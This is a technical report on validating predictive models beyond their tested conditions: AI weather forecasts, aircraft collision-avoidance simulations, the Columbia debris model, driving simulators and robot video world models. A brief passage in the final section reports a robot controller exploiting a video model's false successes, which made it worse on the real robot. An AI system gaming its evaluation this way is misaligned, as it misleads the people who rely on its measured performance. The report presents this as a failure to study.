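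WeatherNext Cyclones addresses the weak winds by also learning from a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Alet and colleagues describe its forecasts of cyclone intensity as the best calibrated so far, to their knowledge. It can also produce 1,000 ensemble members instead of 50, which helps with rare events because an event with a true chance of 1% is absent from about 60% of 50-member ensembles, even when the model is perfect.

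For events beyond anything in the training data, the evidence still favours physical models. Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's high-resolution physical model with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three learned models that give a single forecast without probabilities. The learned models were mostly more accurate over all days in 2020, but the physical model was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the models could hardly forecast values beyond the previous record.

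Testing only on days when a record was broken favours a model that predicts records all the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and the physical model again did better. They expect learned ensembles to have the same difficulty, because these train on the same historical data, but did not test any.

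### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

A record-breaking event may differ from past weather in many ways at once. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, isolated the effect of missing data by removing strong storms themselves. They used an early version of FourCastNet, which predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this for longer forecasts. From ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they made five training sets:

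| Training set | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, roughly Category 3 to 5 storms and 25% of the data |
| Random | The same amount of data, chosen at random from samples without such storms |
| No Western Pacific | Samples with such storms in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Samples with such storms in the tropical North Atlantic |

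The random set controlled for the loss of data. The team trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, counting a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals. They ran every network on each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

The networks trained on the full and random sets forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the starting storm was stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of their forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, while the real storm reached Category 5. Treated as an ensemble, the forecasts gave the real outcome a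 probability of zero, and nothing in them indicated that they were unreliable.

The usual checks would not have caught this. All three groups of networks were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Their training data still contained deep low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but learning from them did not help. Those storms draw their energy from a different process and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

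Training on strong cyclones from other oceans did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 tested storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them did about as well as networks trained on everything. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in that ocean than networks trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. However, the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the strong storms the team removed, compared with about 51% for the Western Pacific, so these networks had lost much less training data.

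Sun and colleagues tested one model on one type of extreme weather, and they say that other extremes need their own experiments. The newer ensembles' good cyclone scores do not contradict their result, because those models had strong cyclones in their training data. Zhang and colleagues also mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. Local records therefore cannot show whether an event lies outside a learned model's tested range, since that depends on whether the training data include the same physical process at that strength anywhere.

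Developers can withhold known extremes from a model's training to test whether it fails on them, without waiting for a real storm, but this takes a lot of computation. Training each network took about a week on four specialised processors, and every further kind of extreme would require a new set of networks trained without it.

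## Aircraft encounter models behind collision-avoidance safety figures

Airliners collide far too rarely for anyone to test a collision-avoidance system against observed collisions, so engineers estimate its benefit by simulation. They need one model of how aircraft come close to each other and another of how pilots respond to a warning, and the resulting safety figure depends on both.

Most large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and height. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for it. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS II, their units coordinate these instructions. A planned successor, ACAS X, takes its advisories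 from a large table that engineers compute in advance.

### Computing a risk ratio

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, describe how MIT Lincoln Laboratory generates close encounters for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An encounter model is a stochastic model that produces pairs of flight paths, as they would be if no collision-avoidance system intervened. Engineers simulate each encounter with and without TCAS and count the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is

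P(near miss | encounter, with TCAS) / P(near miss | encounter, without TCAS).

Suppose 1,000 of ten million simulated encounters end in a near miss without TCAS. With TCAS, 90 of those still do, and the manoeuvres it advises turn 30 otherwise harmless encounters into near misses. The risk ratio is (90 + 30)/1,000 = 0.12, so TCAS reduces the risk of a near miss by 88%. Harmless encounters are simulated as well as dangerous ones because the 30 new near misses would otherwise not be counted.

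Engineers multiply the probability of a near miss per encounter by the frequency of encounters to get a rate per flight hour. Kochenderfer and colleagues put that frequency at 0.021 per hour, so in this example TCAS would reduce near misses from 2.1 to 0.25 per million flight hours. An error in the frequency cancels out of the risk ratio, but an error in the mix of encounters can change it. If TCAS has a risk ratio of 0.05 in fast encounters and 0.4 in slow ones, the overall ratio is 0.085 when slow encounters make up 10% of the near misses without TCAS, and 0.155 when they make up 30%.

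### Nine months of radar data

Lincoln Laboratory built its 2008 model from about 24 million flight hours of recordings, made by more than 120 radars across the United States between December 2007 and August 2008. Software picked out 5.2 million possible encounters. The team then applied stricter tests and removed cases such as formation flights and parallel landings, which left 411,867 encounters.

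Sixteen variables describe an encounter, including the altitude layer, the type of airspace, both aircraft's speeds and the distances at which they pass. A single table of probabilities for every combination would need far more data than the radars had collected. The team used a Bayesian network instead, which gives the probabilities of each variable for given values of only a few others. A computer generates an encounter in steps:

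1. It draws an altitude layer. About 48% of the recorded encounters were in the lowest layer, from 1,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground.
2. It draws a type of airspace, using the probabilities for that layer. In the lowest layer, the airspace around the busiest airports has a probability of 11.4%.
3. It draws the remaining variables in the same way, including the horizontal and vertical miss distances.
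4. For each second, it draws new vertical speeds and turn rates from a second network. An aircraft flying level in the lowest layer has a 99.7% chance of still flying level a second later.
5. It positions the two flight paths so that the aircraft pass at the chosen distances.

The path normally runs from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after it. In the second network, each aircraft's next movement depends on its own current movement and the altitude layer, but not on the other aircraft's movement. The model therefore can't represent a pilot who reacts to the other aircraft's latest turn, although it can reproduce typical combinations of speeds and angles.

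Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the model on two features that they had not built into it:

| | Radar data | 10,000 generated encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft cross in altitude | 12.46% | 11.42% |
| Aircraft are already close 40 seconds before the closest approach | 0.34% | 0.56% |

They took these results as a sign that the model is realistic. Both differences are more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The first is too small to matter much. The second means the model generates about 65% too many slow-closing encounters, which are known to make TCAS less effective.

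### Near misses in the data

Agreement on common features is weak evidence that a model represents near misses accurately, because near misses are so rare. If one encounter in 10,000 is a near miss, the radar data contain about 41. A model that produced near misses at twice that rate would shift the distribution of encounters by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a histogram, but it would double the estimated near-miss rate. The risk ratio would also be wrong if the extra near misses were unusually easy or hard to resolve.

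The radars also measured close passes poorly. Aircraft reported their altitude in steps of 100 feet, as large as the vertical limit that defines a near miss. Short-range radars recorded a position about every 5 seconds, during which an aircraft at 250 knots travels 2,100 feet, so the team smoothed and interpolated the paths. The model sorts horizontal miss distances into four bins, the smallest of which runs from 0 to 0.1 nautical miles, or 608 feet. If it spreads encounters evenly within that bin, 82% of them pass within 500 feet because of the bin's width, regardless of what the radars recorded inside it.

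Engineers can avoid simulating millions of harmless encounters by using importance sampling. They draw small miss distances more often than the encounter model does, so that about 17% of the encounters would be near misses without TCAS. They then weight each result to correct for this, so an encounter drawn a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much. This makes the estimate more precise for the same amount of computing. But the weights come from the encounter model, so if its probability for close passes is wrong, the error remains however many encounters they simulate.

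Some of the recorded aircraft may also have been following TCAS advisories, which would make the encounters look safer than they would have been without TCAS. The team could not tell which aircraft these were and left them in, arguing that US pilots respond to advisories relatively rarely. A later European model, built from more than 12 million flight hours, removed the effect where a radar had recorded the advisory. The 2008 model also covers only pairs of aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later found that encounters with several aircraft, though rarer, were more frequent than engineers had expected.

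### Proofs about ACAS X

A proof can cover every encounter that fits its assumptions, however rare. Checking the ACAS X table directly would be impractical because, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), its 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions give rise to at least half a trillion cases. In work published in 2015 and 2017, Jeannin and colleagues instead proved which positions and speeds make each kind of advisory safe. Engineers can then compare the table with these results.

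*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the basic theorem. In each round, the system either issues an advisory that is safe in the current position or keeps the old one. The pilot then accelerates, and both aircraft move. If the aircraft start in a safe region, they never collide, however many rounds follow. As in the proof about the braking car, the theorem holds only under stated assumptions, such as a limit on the pilot's reaction time.

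For example, suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and one crew receives an advisory to climb. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second. The acceleration takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet of the required 100 feet of vertical separation take another 2.4 seconds. The advisory is safe if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, provided the other aircraft stays level. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the advisory must come 15.6 seconds before. If the other aircraft begins an identical climb at the same moment, the two stay at the same height however early the advisory comes.

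Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with a version of ACAS X then under development and found positions where its advisory conflicted with the theorem. Each conflict gives engineers a specific case to examine, which random simulation might never have produced. It isn't always a design error, because the basic theorem requires an advisory that never needs a follow-up, and ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice later. The proof also doesn't show how often aircraft reach these positions, so engineers still need the encounter model to judge how much a conflict matters.

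The 2021 work relaxes the assumption about the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot decides independently and may make the situation worse, perhaps out of confusion. It still assumes that the crew receiving the advisory acts in good faith and tries to avoid a collision.

### Pilots who do not respond

Simulations commonly assume that pilots follow a resolution advisory within 5 seconds. Kochenderfer and colleagues' remark about low response rates in the United States makes it more plausible that TCAS had little effect on their radar data, but it weakens any risk ratio that assumes full compliance. In the earlier example, the risk ratio was 0.12. If only a share c of crews respond as assumed and the rest fly on as if they had no TCAS, it becomes

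0.12c + (1 − c).

The risk ratio is 0.34 when 75% of crews respond and 0.56 when 50% do. At 50%, improving the response rate would reduce the risk far more than any refinement of the advisories.

This calculation may be too pessimistic. TCAS often issues advisories when aircraft are safely using visual separation, and pilots who already see the other aircraft may have reason to ignore them. If most ignored advisories come from harmless encounters, compliance in dangerous ones could be much higher than the average. Engineers would need to measure pilots' responses separately in encounters that were heading for a near miss, which are again the ones with the fewest data. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because it treats doing the opposite of an advisory as no worse than doing nothing.

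### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had told the passenger jet to descend. TCAS then told its crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo jet's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

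TCAS can reverse an advisory when an encounter is getting worse, for instance by telling a descending crew to climb. But Version 7.0 did not allow reversals while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, and two aircraft descending together can stay that close until they collide. A simulation that assumes every crew follows its advisory can't reproduce this sequence, however many encounters it includes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) explains that the reversal logic rested on assumptions and engineering judgement that engineers had to reconsider after experience in service.

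According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), version 7.1 lets TCAS monitor whether the crew complies and reverse its advice when the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically. It also replaced "Adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "Level off". FlightGlobal reported an estimate that, without the upgrade, the two weaknesses these changes address together carried a risk equivalent to one mid-air collision every three years in European airspace, more than 25 times the tolerable rate.

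The estimate is based on very few observations. Analysts who reviewed it using 3.4 million flight hours of British and French recordings from 2009 found two events of each kind. With four events in total, the true rate could plausibly be from about a quarter to two and a half times the observed one. Even the low end would have been well above the tolerable rate, so the case for the upgrade did not depend on a precise figure.

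### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Only the airliner had TCAS II. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the airliner's crew received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. TCAS does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground, and under the airline's manual, crews are not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

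The collision was therefore outside the conditions in which TCAS issues resolution advisories, its instructions to the crew. It was also outside the tested range of the 2008 encounter model, because Lincoln Laboratory had discarded encounters below 1,000 feet, where TCAS issues no such advisories. A risk ratio calculated from that model can be correct for the encounters it covers and still overstate the protection TCAS gives over a whole flight. If a fifth of the near misses that would occur without TCAS were below the cutoff, a ratio of 0.12 above it would mean an overall ratio of 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2, or about 0.30.

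Engineers had set the height limit because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger advisories for aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. The published helicopter route passed beneath the approach to the runway. A helicopter flying along the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have had about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner on the normal approach path, less than the 100 feet used to define a near miss.

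Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment, running each case at least 100 times with varied measurement errors:

| Change | Reduction in the probability of a near miss |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the airliner, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, on the helicopter, with the airliner's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

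ACAS Xa has the same height limits as TCAS, so without lower limits it would not have issued a resolution advisory either. The simulated pilots followed every resolution advisory after 5 seconds, but the real approach included a low turn at night in gusting wind. When two airline crews flew that approach in a simulator, one captain received a traffic advisory and began looking for the other aircraft. His own aircraft was then too high on the approach path, so he abandoned the landing. He said afterwards that he had very little attention to spare. If only half of crews followed the resolution advisory in time, the 90% reduction would become 45%. Every run started from the same accident, so the results do not show how many unnecessary advisories a lower limit would cause at other airports.

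Across more general sets of encounters, FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% compared with TCAS and issued 65% fewer alerts. European regulators accepted it in March 2025, but the NTSB reported in January 2026 that it was not in operational use. ACAS Xr is still under development. Its draft design stops issuing advisories below 200 feet, the maximum height of the helicopter route, so in some of the simulated runs it could not warn the crew at all.

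## The Columbia debris model used outside its tested range

Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model did not cover the low altitudes at which the two aircraft collided near Washington. In January 2003, engineers used a damage model called Crater even further outside its tested range to judge whether the space shuttle Columbia could return safely. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered the wing through a hole and melted its aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

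### What Crater predicted

Fragile tiles protected the shuttle's underside from heat, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, which is tough but brittle, protected the front edges of its wings. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers on the Apollo programme wrote the original equation in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids. Others adapted it for shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985, and they mostly used it on launch day to assess falling ice. It gives the depth, p, to which debris penetrates a tile:

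p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here L, d and ρ are the debris's length, diameter and density, and V is its speed into the tile. V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments.

Two days after launch, engineers at Boeing estimated the foam's size and speed from video and ran Crater:

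| | Crater's validated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Target | Single tiles | A wing covered in tiles |

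Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The foam's size largely explains this prediction. The largest test cylinder was 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch across. For a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across, at the same speed and density, the equation gives a hole about 11 times as deep.

The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth of holes made by small projectiles in tests, and because its equation ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* quotes Boeing's report to NASA, which described Crater as "designed to be conservative". The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of debris.

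For the wing's front edge, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice, 3.75 inches long and 0.875 inches across. It indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the possible paths the team had calculated, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. The team judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle, because foam is less dense than ice. But the piece was so large that it weighed about 1.67 pounds, roughly 22 times as much as a solid ice cylinder of the tested size. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the mission's managers never received a full account of the assumptions.

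### Firing foam at a wing panel

Investigators later fired foam blocks of the estimated weight from a gas gun at panels from other shuttles. The first block cracked a panel from Discovery. The second hit panel 8 from Atlantis at 777 feet per second and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. Investigators had already identified panel 8, from other evidence, as the most likely site of the real strike.

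The tiles did much better in tests on a landing gear door, where foam hitting at less than 20 degrees did insignificant damage to them. The engineers were therefore probably right that Crater overestimated the damage to tiles. Their fatal error was to also overrule a formula that predicted penetration of the wing's edge. They could not have learned from the small-projectile tests which of the two judgements was sound.

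### Why "conservative" has a range

Crater's testers had used only small projectiles because they believed large debris could never hit the shuttle. They therefore thought the tests covered every condition in which anyone would use the model. An earlier flight, STS-112, had cast doubt on this when it lost a piece of foam of similar size, which struck a booster rocket instead of the wing.

Predicting between tested conditions is interpolation, and predicting beyond them is extrapolation. In an example from the National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), experimenters drop a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres. They fit a model of gravity and air resistance to the fall times and use it to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. The softball's radius and density lie between those of the other balls, so the prediction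 is an interpolation for those variables, but it is an extrapolation for height. The softball's surface may also differ in smoothness, which affects air resistance but is not a variable in the model.

A conservative damage model is one that predicts more damage than occurs. Suppose a formula predicts a depth of 2√s for debris of size s, and the true depth is s. Tests at sizes from 0.5 to 2 would find the formula conservative every time:

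| Size | Predicted depth | True depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

At size 9, the formula predicts only two-thirds of the true depth. Overprediction in the tests is a reason to expect overprediction elsewhere only if the same cause is present. The tile's dense lower layer is present whatever hits the tile, so the argument based on it was the better of the team's two. But no test had shown whether that layer could stop a piece so large.

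### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage compares each variable with its tested range. Columbia's foam was within Crater's limits for density, speed and the ratio of length to diameter, but far outside them for diameter and volume. Being within the limits for the ratio is weak evidence of coverage, because a grain of foam and a car-sized block can have the same ratio. Checking variables separately also misses untested combinations. An engineer who tests a car's brakes on warm, wet roads and cold, dry roads has covered both temperature and moisture, but hasn't tested the brakes on cold, wet roads, where ice can form.

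Engineers can check which combinations of values have been tested by dividing each variable's range into bands and counting how many of the resulting cells contain a test. With five bands per variable, two variables give 25 cells and ten give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. Testing every one of those cells once would take more than 18 years at one test a minute, nonstop, and a thousand tests would cover at most about 0.01% of them. One test per cell would be enough only if the model's error hardly varied within a cell. If it varied more, the bands would have to be narrower, and halving their width would multiply the number of cells by 1,024.

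Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of bands instead of every combination of all ten. There are 1,125 such pairs, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. This assumes that no serious error depends on three or more variables taking particular values together. Testers can also weight each cell by how often the system will operate in it. If most operation falls within a small share of the cells, a modest number of tests can give a high coverage figure. However, that figure would have been almost the same whether or not the tests included a large piece of foam hitting a wing.

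Engineers can avoid choosing bands by measuring the distance to the nearest test. Suppose they rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1, and a test is informative about all conditions within a distance of 0.5. A single test in the middle then covers 79% of the space if there are two variables, but 0.25% if there are ten. The result also depends on how the engineers weigh the variables, for instance whether two extra inches of diameter count as much as 100 extra feet per second. The National Research Council wrote that most practitioners consider this kind of nearness important, but that the problem of defining it rigorously remained unsolved.

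### What can stand in for dense tests

Engineers rarely have tests throughout a model's operating range, so they need another reason to expect the model to hold between and beyond the tests. Physical theory often provides one. For example, gravity acts on a softball at 100 metres almost exactly as it does at 60, though air resistance at higher speeds is less certain. *Impact Modeling* (Walker, 2003), an analysis for the Columbia investigation, found a simple theory of damage for the tiles but none for the wing panels, the part that failed, because their shape and ways of bending were too complicated.

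*Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance* (2012) discusses forecasts of ageing that may extend orders of magnitude beyond the validated conditions. Researchers can speed up ageing by heating a material, and they often assume that its rate follows the Arrhenius law. Under this law, the rate is proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the reaction's energy barrier, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. For a barrier of 80 kilojoules per mole, 60 days at 85°C are equivalent to about 37 years at 25°C if the same reaction dominates at both temperatures. If a different reaction dominates at 25°C, with a barrier of only 50 kilojoules per mole, and both reactions run equally fast at 85°C, the test is equivalent to less than five years at 25°C.

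If damage never decreases as debris gets larger or faster, a test with the largest and fastest possible piece gives an upper limit on the damage from any other piece. With ten variables of this kind, one test can replace nearly ten million cells. Crater's tests used small pieces, so they put no upper limit on the damage from a large one. Some variables also have no obvious worst value. The Columbia investigators fired foam at fibreglass panels and found that a block turned by 30 degrees produced a greater local force than an unturned one, because its full edge met the panel.

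A small experiment can represent a large one when the result depends only on certain ratios, such as length to diameter. Crater's equation assumes this kind of scaling, so if debris doubles in every dimension and keeps its speed and density, the predicted hole becomes exactly twice as deep. This is right only if the material is equally strong at both scales and no fixed dimension of the target affects the result. But a tile's thickness and the depth of its dense layer stay the same however large the debris is.

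When engineers can run only a few tests, they can choose the conditions they expect to be worst. The Columbia investigators had few spare panels and could fire at each only once, because hidden cracks from the first shot would have affected a second result. They used structural calculations to aim the foam where it would load the panel most. This method is only as good as the calculations, and in the test on the panel from Discovery, a rib broke at a lower stress than predicted. A hole still proves that foam can break a panel, but an intact panel would not have ruled out a break at a worse angle or point of impact.

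### Guidance since the accident

NASA developed a standard for models partly in response to the accident investigators' findings. The latest version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), requires engineers either to stay within a model's validated domain or to attach a warning to its results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. Reports to decision makers must also include an estimate of the results' uncertainty or a plain statement that none exists.

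For Columbia, the warning would have stated that the foam was three times the maximum tested diameter and about 400 times the maximum tested volume, which managers were never fully told. But the standard accepts a qualitative assessment of the consequences, so Boeing's engineers could have complied by writing down their existing view that Crater overestimates damage.

NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4, and each project chooses the level it needs. The test points must "significantly span" the operating conditions at level 3 and "completely span" them at level 4. The standard defines the validated domain as the region that encloses the successful comparisons, but does not specify how densely the tests must fill it. A project could therefore test the extremes of every variable and claim a wide domain that contains very few tests.

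A handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026), advises developers to make software check whether its inputs exceed the model's limits. It also warns against comparing a model with data before checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Without that check, agreement with the data is not a reliable reason to trust the model in other scenarios, because a programming error may have no effect until the inputs change.

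Engineers cannot learn from either document how far to trust an extrapolation. The National Research Council called it an open question how to adjust a prediction and its uncertainty for cases like the softball, and recommended at least judging qualitatively whether the model's assumptions still hold. In some cases, engineers can look at the real system instead. Columbia's crew could have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. On 19 January, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection emailed a manager to ask whether anyone had requested a crew inspection, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, he never received an answer.

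## Driving simulators and learned video models compared with real trials

The Columbia investigators tested a prediction after the accident by firing foam at a real wing panel. Developers of automated cars can compare predictions with reality before anyone is hurt. They look for dangerous situations in a simulator, then stage some of them on a test track. They need the simulator because exhaustive testing in the real world is costly, impractical and dangerous (Ničković, 2026, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*). Robot developers have recently begun to replace the simulator with a neural network that generates video.

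### Searching a simulator for failures

A test starts from a scenario, which engineers can describe at four levels. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of the car". An abstract scenario puts this into a formal language that software can read. A logical scenario adds ranges of values, such as a distance of 10 to 40 metres between the car and the pedestrian when the pedestrian steps out, and a pause of up to 3 seconds. A concrete scenario sets a single value for each quantity, so a simulator can run it.

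The engineers also need a score that measures how close a run came to breaking a rule. If the rule is that the car must stay at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, the score can be

the smallest distance during the run − 2.5 metres.

A negative score means the car broke the rule. In search-based falsification, an optimiser runs a few concrete scenarios, keeps those with the lowest scores, changes their values slightly and repeats until a score falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.

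Suppose the score is 6 metres when the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of the car, 3 metres at 30 and 0.5 metres at 20. The car passes all three tests, but the falling score suggests trying 18 metres next. If the simulator reported only "pass" or "fail", all three results would be the same and the optimiser would have no trend to follow. Random sampling would need 10,000 runs on average to find a failure that occurs in one setting out of 10,000.

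The search can still miss failures. If the score has several low points, the optimiser may settle at one where the car barely keeps to the rule and never reach another where it hits the pedestrian. The score also does not account for speed, so a car that creeps to within 2 metres of the pedestrian and stops gets −0.5, the same as a car that passes at that distance at 50 km/h. Engineers who care more about the second case have to include speed in the score.

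A litmus test runs on a real chip, so an outcome the memory model forbids is evidence against the model. A search in a simulator uses no real car, so it tests the driving software but not the simulator. Any failure it finds refutes the claim that the software obeys the rule in every simulated version of the scenario. But the real car might not fail in the same situation, because its brakes may be better than the simulated ones. The number of failures is also a poor guide to how often they would happen on the road, because the optimiser is designed to find them.

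### Replaying simulated cases on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a simulator with a real automated car, using the hesitating pedestrian and the 2.5-metre rule. They sampled 1,294 concrete cases without an optimiser and simulated each one. They then chose seven of the cases and staged them on a test track, for a total of 23 runs:

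| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track about nine times as often as cases that were safe in simulation. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to stage, since a team with limited track time would find more problems by starting with the simulated failures.

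The single dangerous run in the second row matters to anyone who wants to rely on the simulator's safe results. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one dangerous run would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 28%, and the runs were repeats of only seven cases. If the true rate were one in 15, about 67 of every 1,000 cases that a developer's software passed in simulation would be unsafe on the track. Fremont and colleagues consider the simulator too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car.

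Small differences between a simulation and a real trial can change the result. A car travelling at 18 km/h covers 2.5 metres in half a second, so a brake that responds slightly late, or a pedestrian dummy that starts slightly early, can use up the whole safety margin. The real camera or laser scanner may also lose the pedestrian for a few frames, and the software may then delay braking, even though it would have braked in time with the simulator's cleaner data.

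Engineers can learn more from each replay by comparing the scores instead of the results. If the simulated car stayed 4 metres away and the real one 3, both runs were safe, but the simulator was wrong by a metre. As with the widened robot models, engineers could use the largest error in their replays as an allowance and treat a simulated case as safe only if its score exceeds that allowance. If they replay seven independent cases and future cases are drawn in the same way, the next error has an average probability of at least 7/8, or 87.5%, of staying within the allowance. The replays do not justify that figure if someone picked the cases for being interesting.

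The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers who submit simulation results to show that the simulation is credible, including how accurately it reproduces measured data and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. A single accuracy figure would be a poor way to meet this requirement, because it counts false alarms, which take up engineers' time, the same as missed dangers, which can kill people. The simulated and real results agreed in 19 of the 23 track runs, or 83%, but three of the four disagreements were false alarms and the fourth was a danger that the simulation missed.

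### Generated video in place of a real robot

Robots that handle objects are also slow to test. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, cite an evaluation of one robot controller that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. A conventional simulator is faster, but someone has to build every scene in it, and it often handles cloth and contact between objects badly. A video model learns from recordings instead, and developers use it as follows:

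1. They give the video model a picture of a real scene.
2. The robot's controller receives the same picture and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and chooses its next few movements.
3. The video model generates the frames that it predicts would follow from those movements.
4. The controller receives the new frames and chooses its next movements, and so on until the task ends.
5. A person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

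Roboticists call these networks world models, but they produce video rather than a description precise enough to prove things about. They are more like simulators that are learned instead of written by hand. Errors accumulate because the model generates each segment of video from the previous one. When Ma and colleagues extended videos to 40 seconds, the videos from several general-purpose models started plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity.

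Most recordings of robots come from people demonstrating a task correctly, so the training data contain few dropped or missed objects. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, found that the most common error of models trained on human-collected data was "hallucinated success", in which the generated robot completes a task that the real one failed. A controller trained inside such a model learned to exploit these false successes and became worse on the real robot.

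To fix this, the researchers let a robot play unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. One AI model proposed tasks based on the scene, in deliberately varied wording, and another attempted them. It often failed, so the 30 hours of recordings contained many slips, collisions and missed grasps. A model trained on 6 hours of play predicted successful runs about as accurately as one trained on 6 hours of demonstrations, and it predicted slips, collisions and missed grasps more accurately.

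### How closely success rates agree

Yin and colleagues then tested 18 controllers in 20 real trials and 50 generated ones each, and compared the real and generated success rates. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Chance explains part of the gap between 0.88 and 1. For a controller that succeeds half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points over 20 trials and 7 over 50. If the controllers' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, even a perfect video model would have an expected correlation of about 0.93. So 0.88 is close to the best result this number of trials could show. However, all the trials took place in one laboratory, with three small sets of objects.

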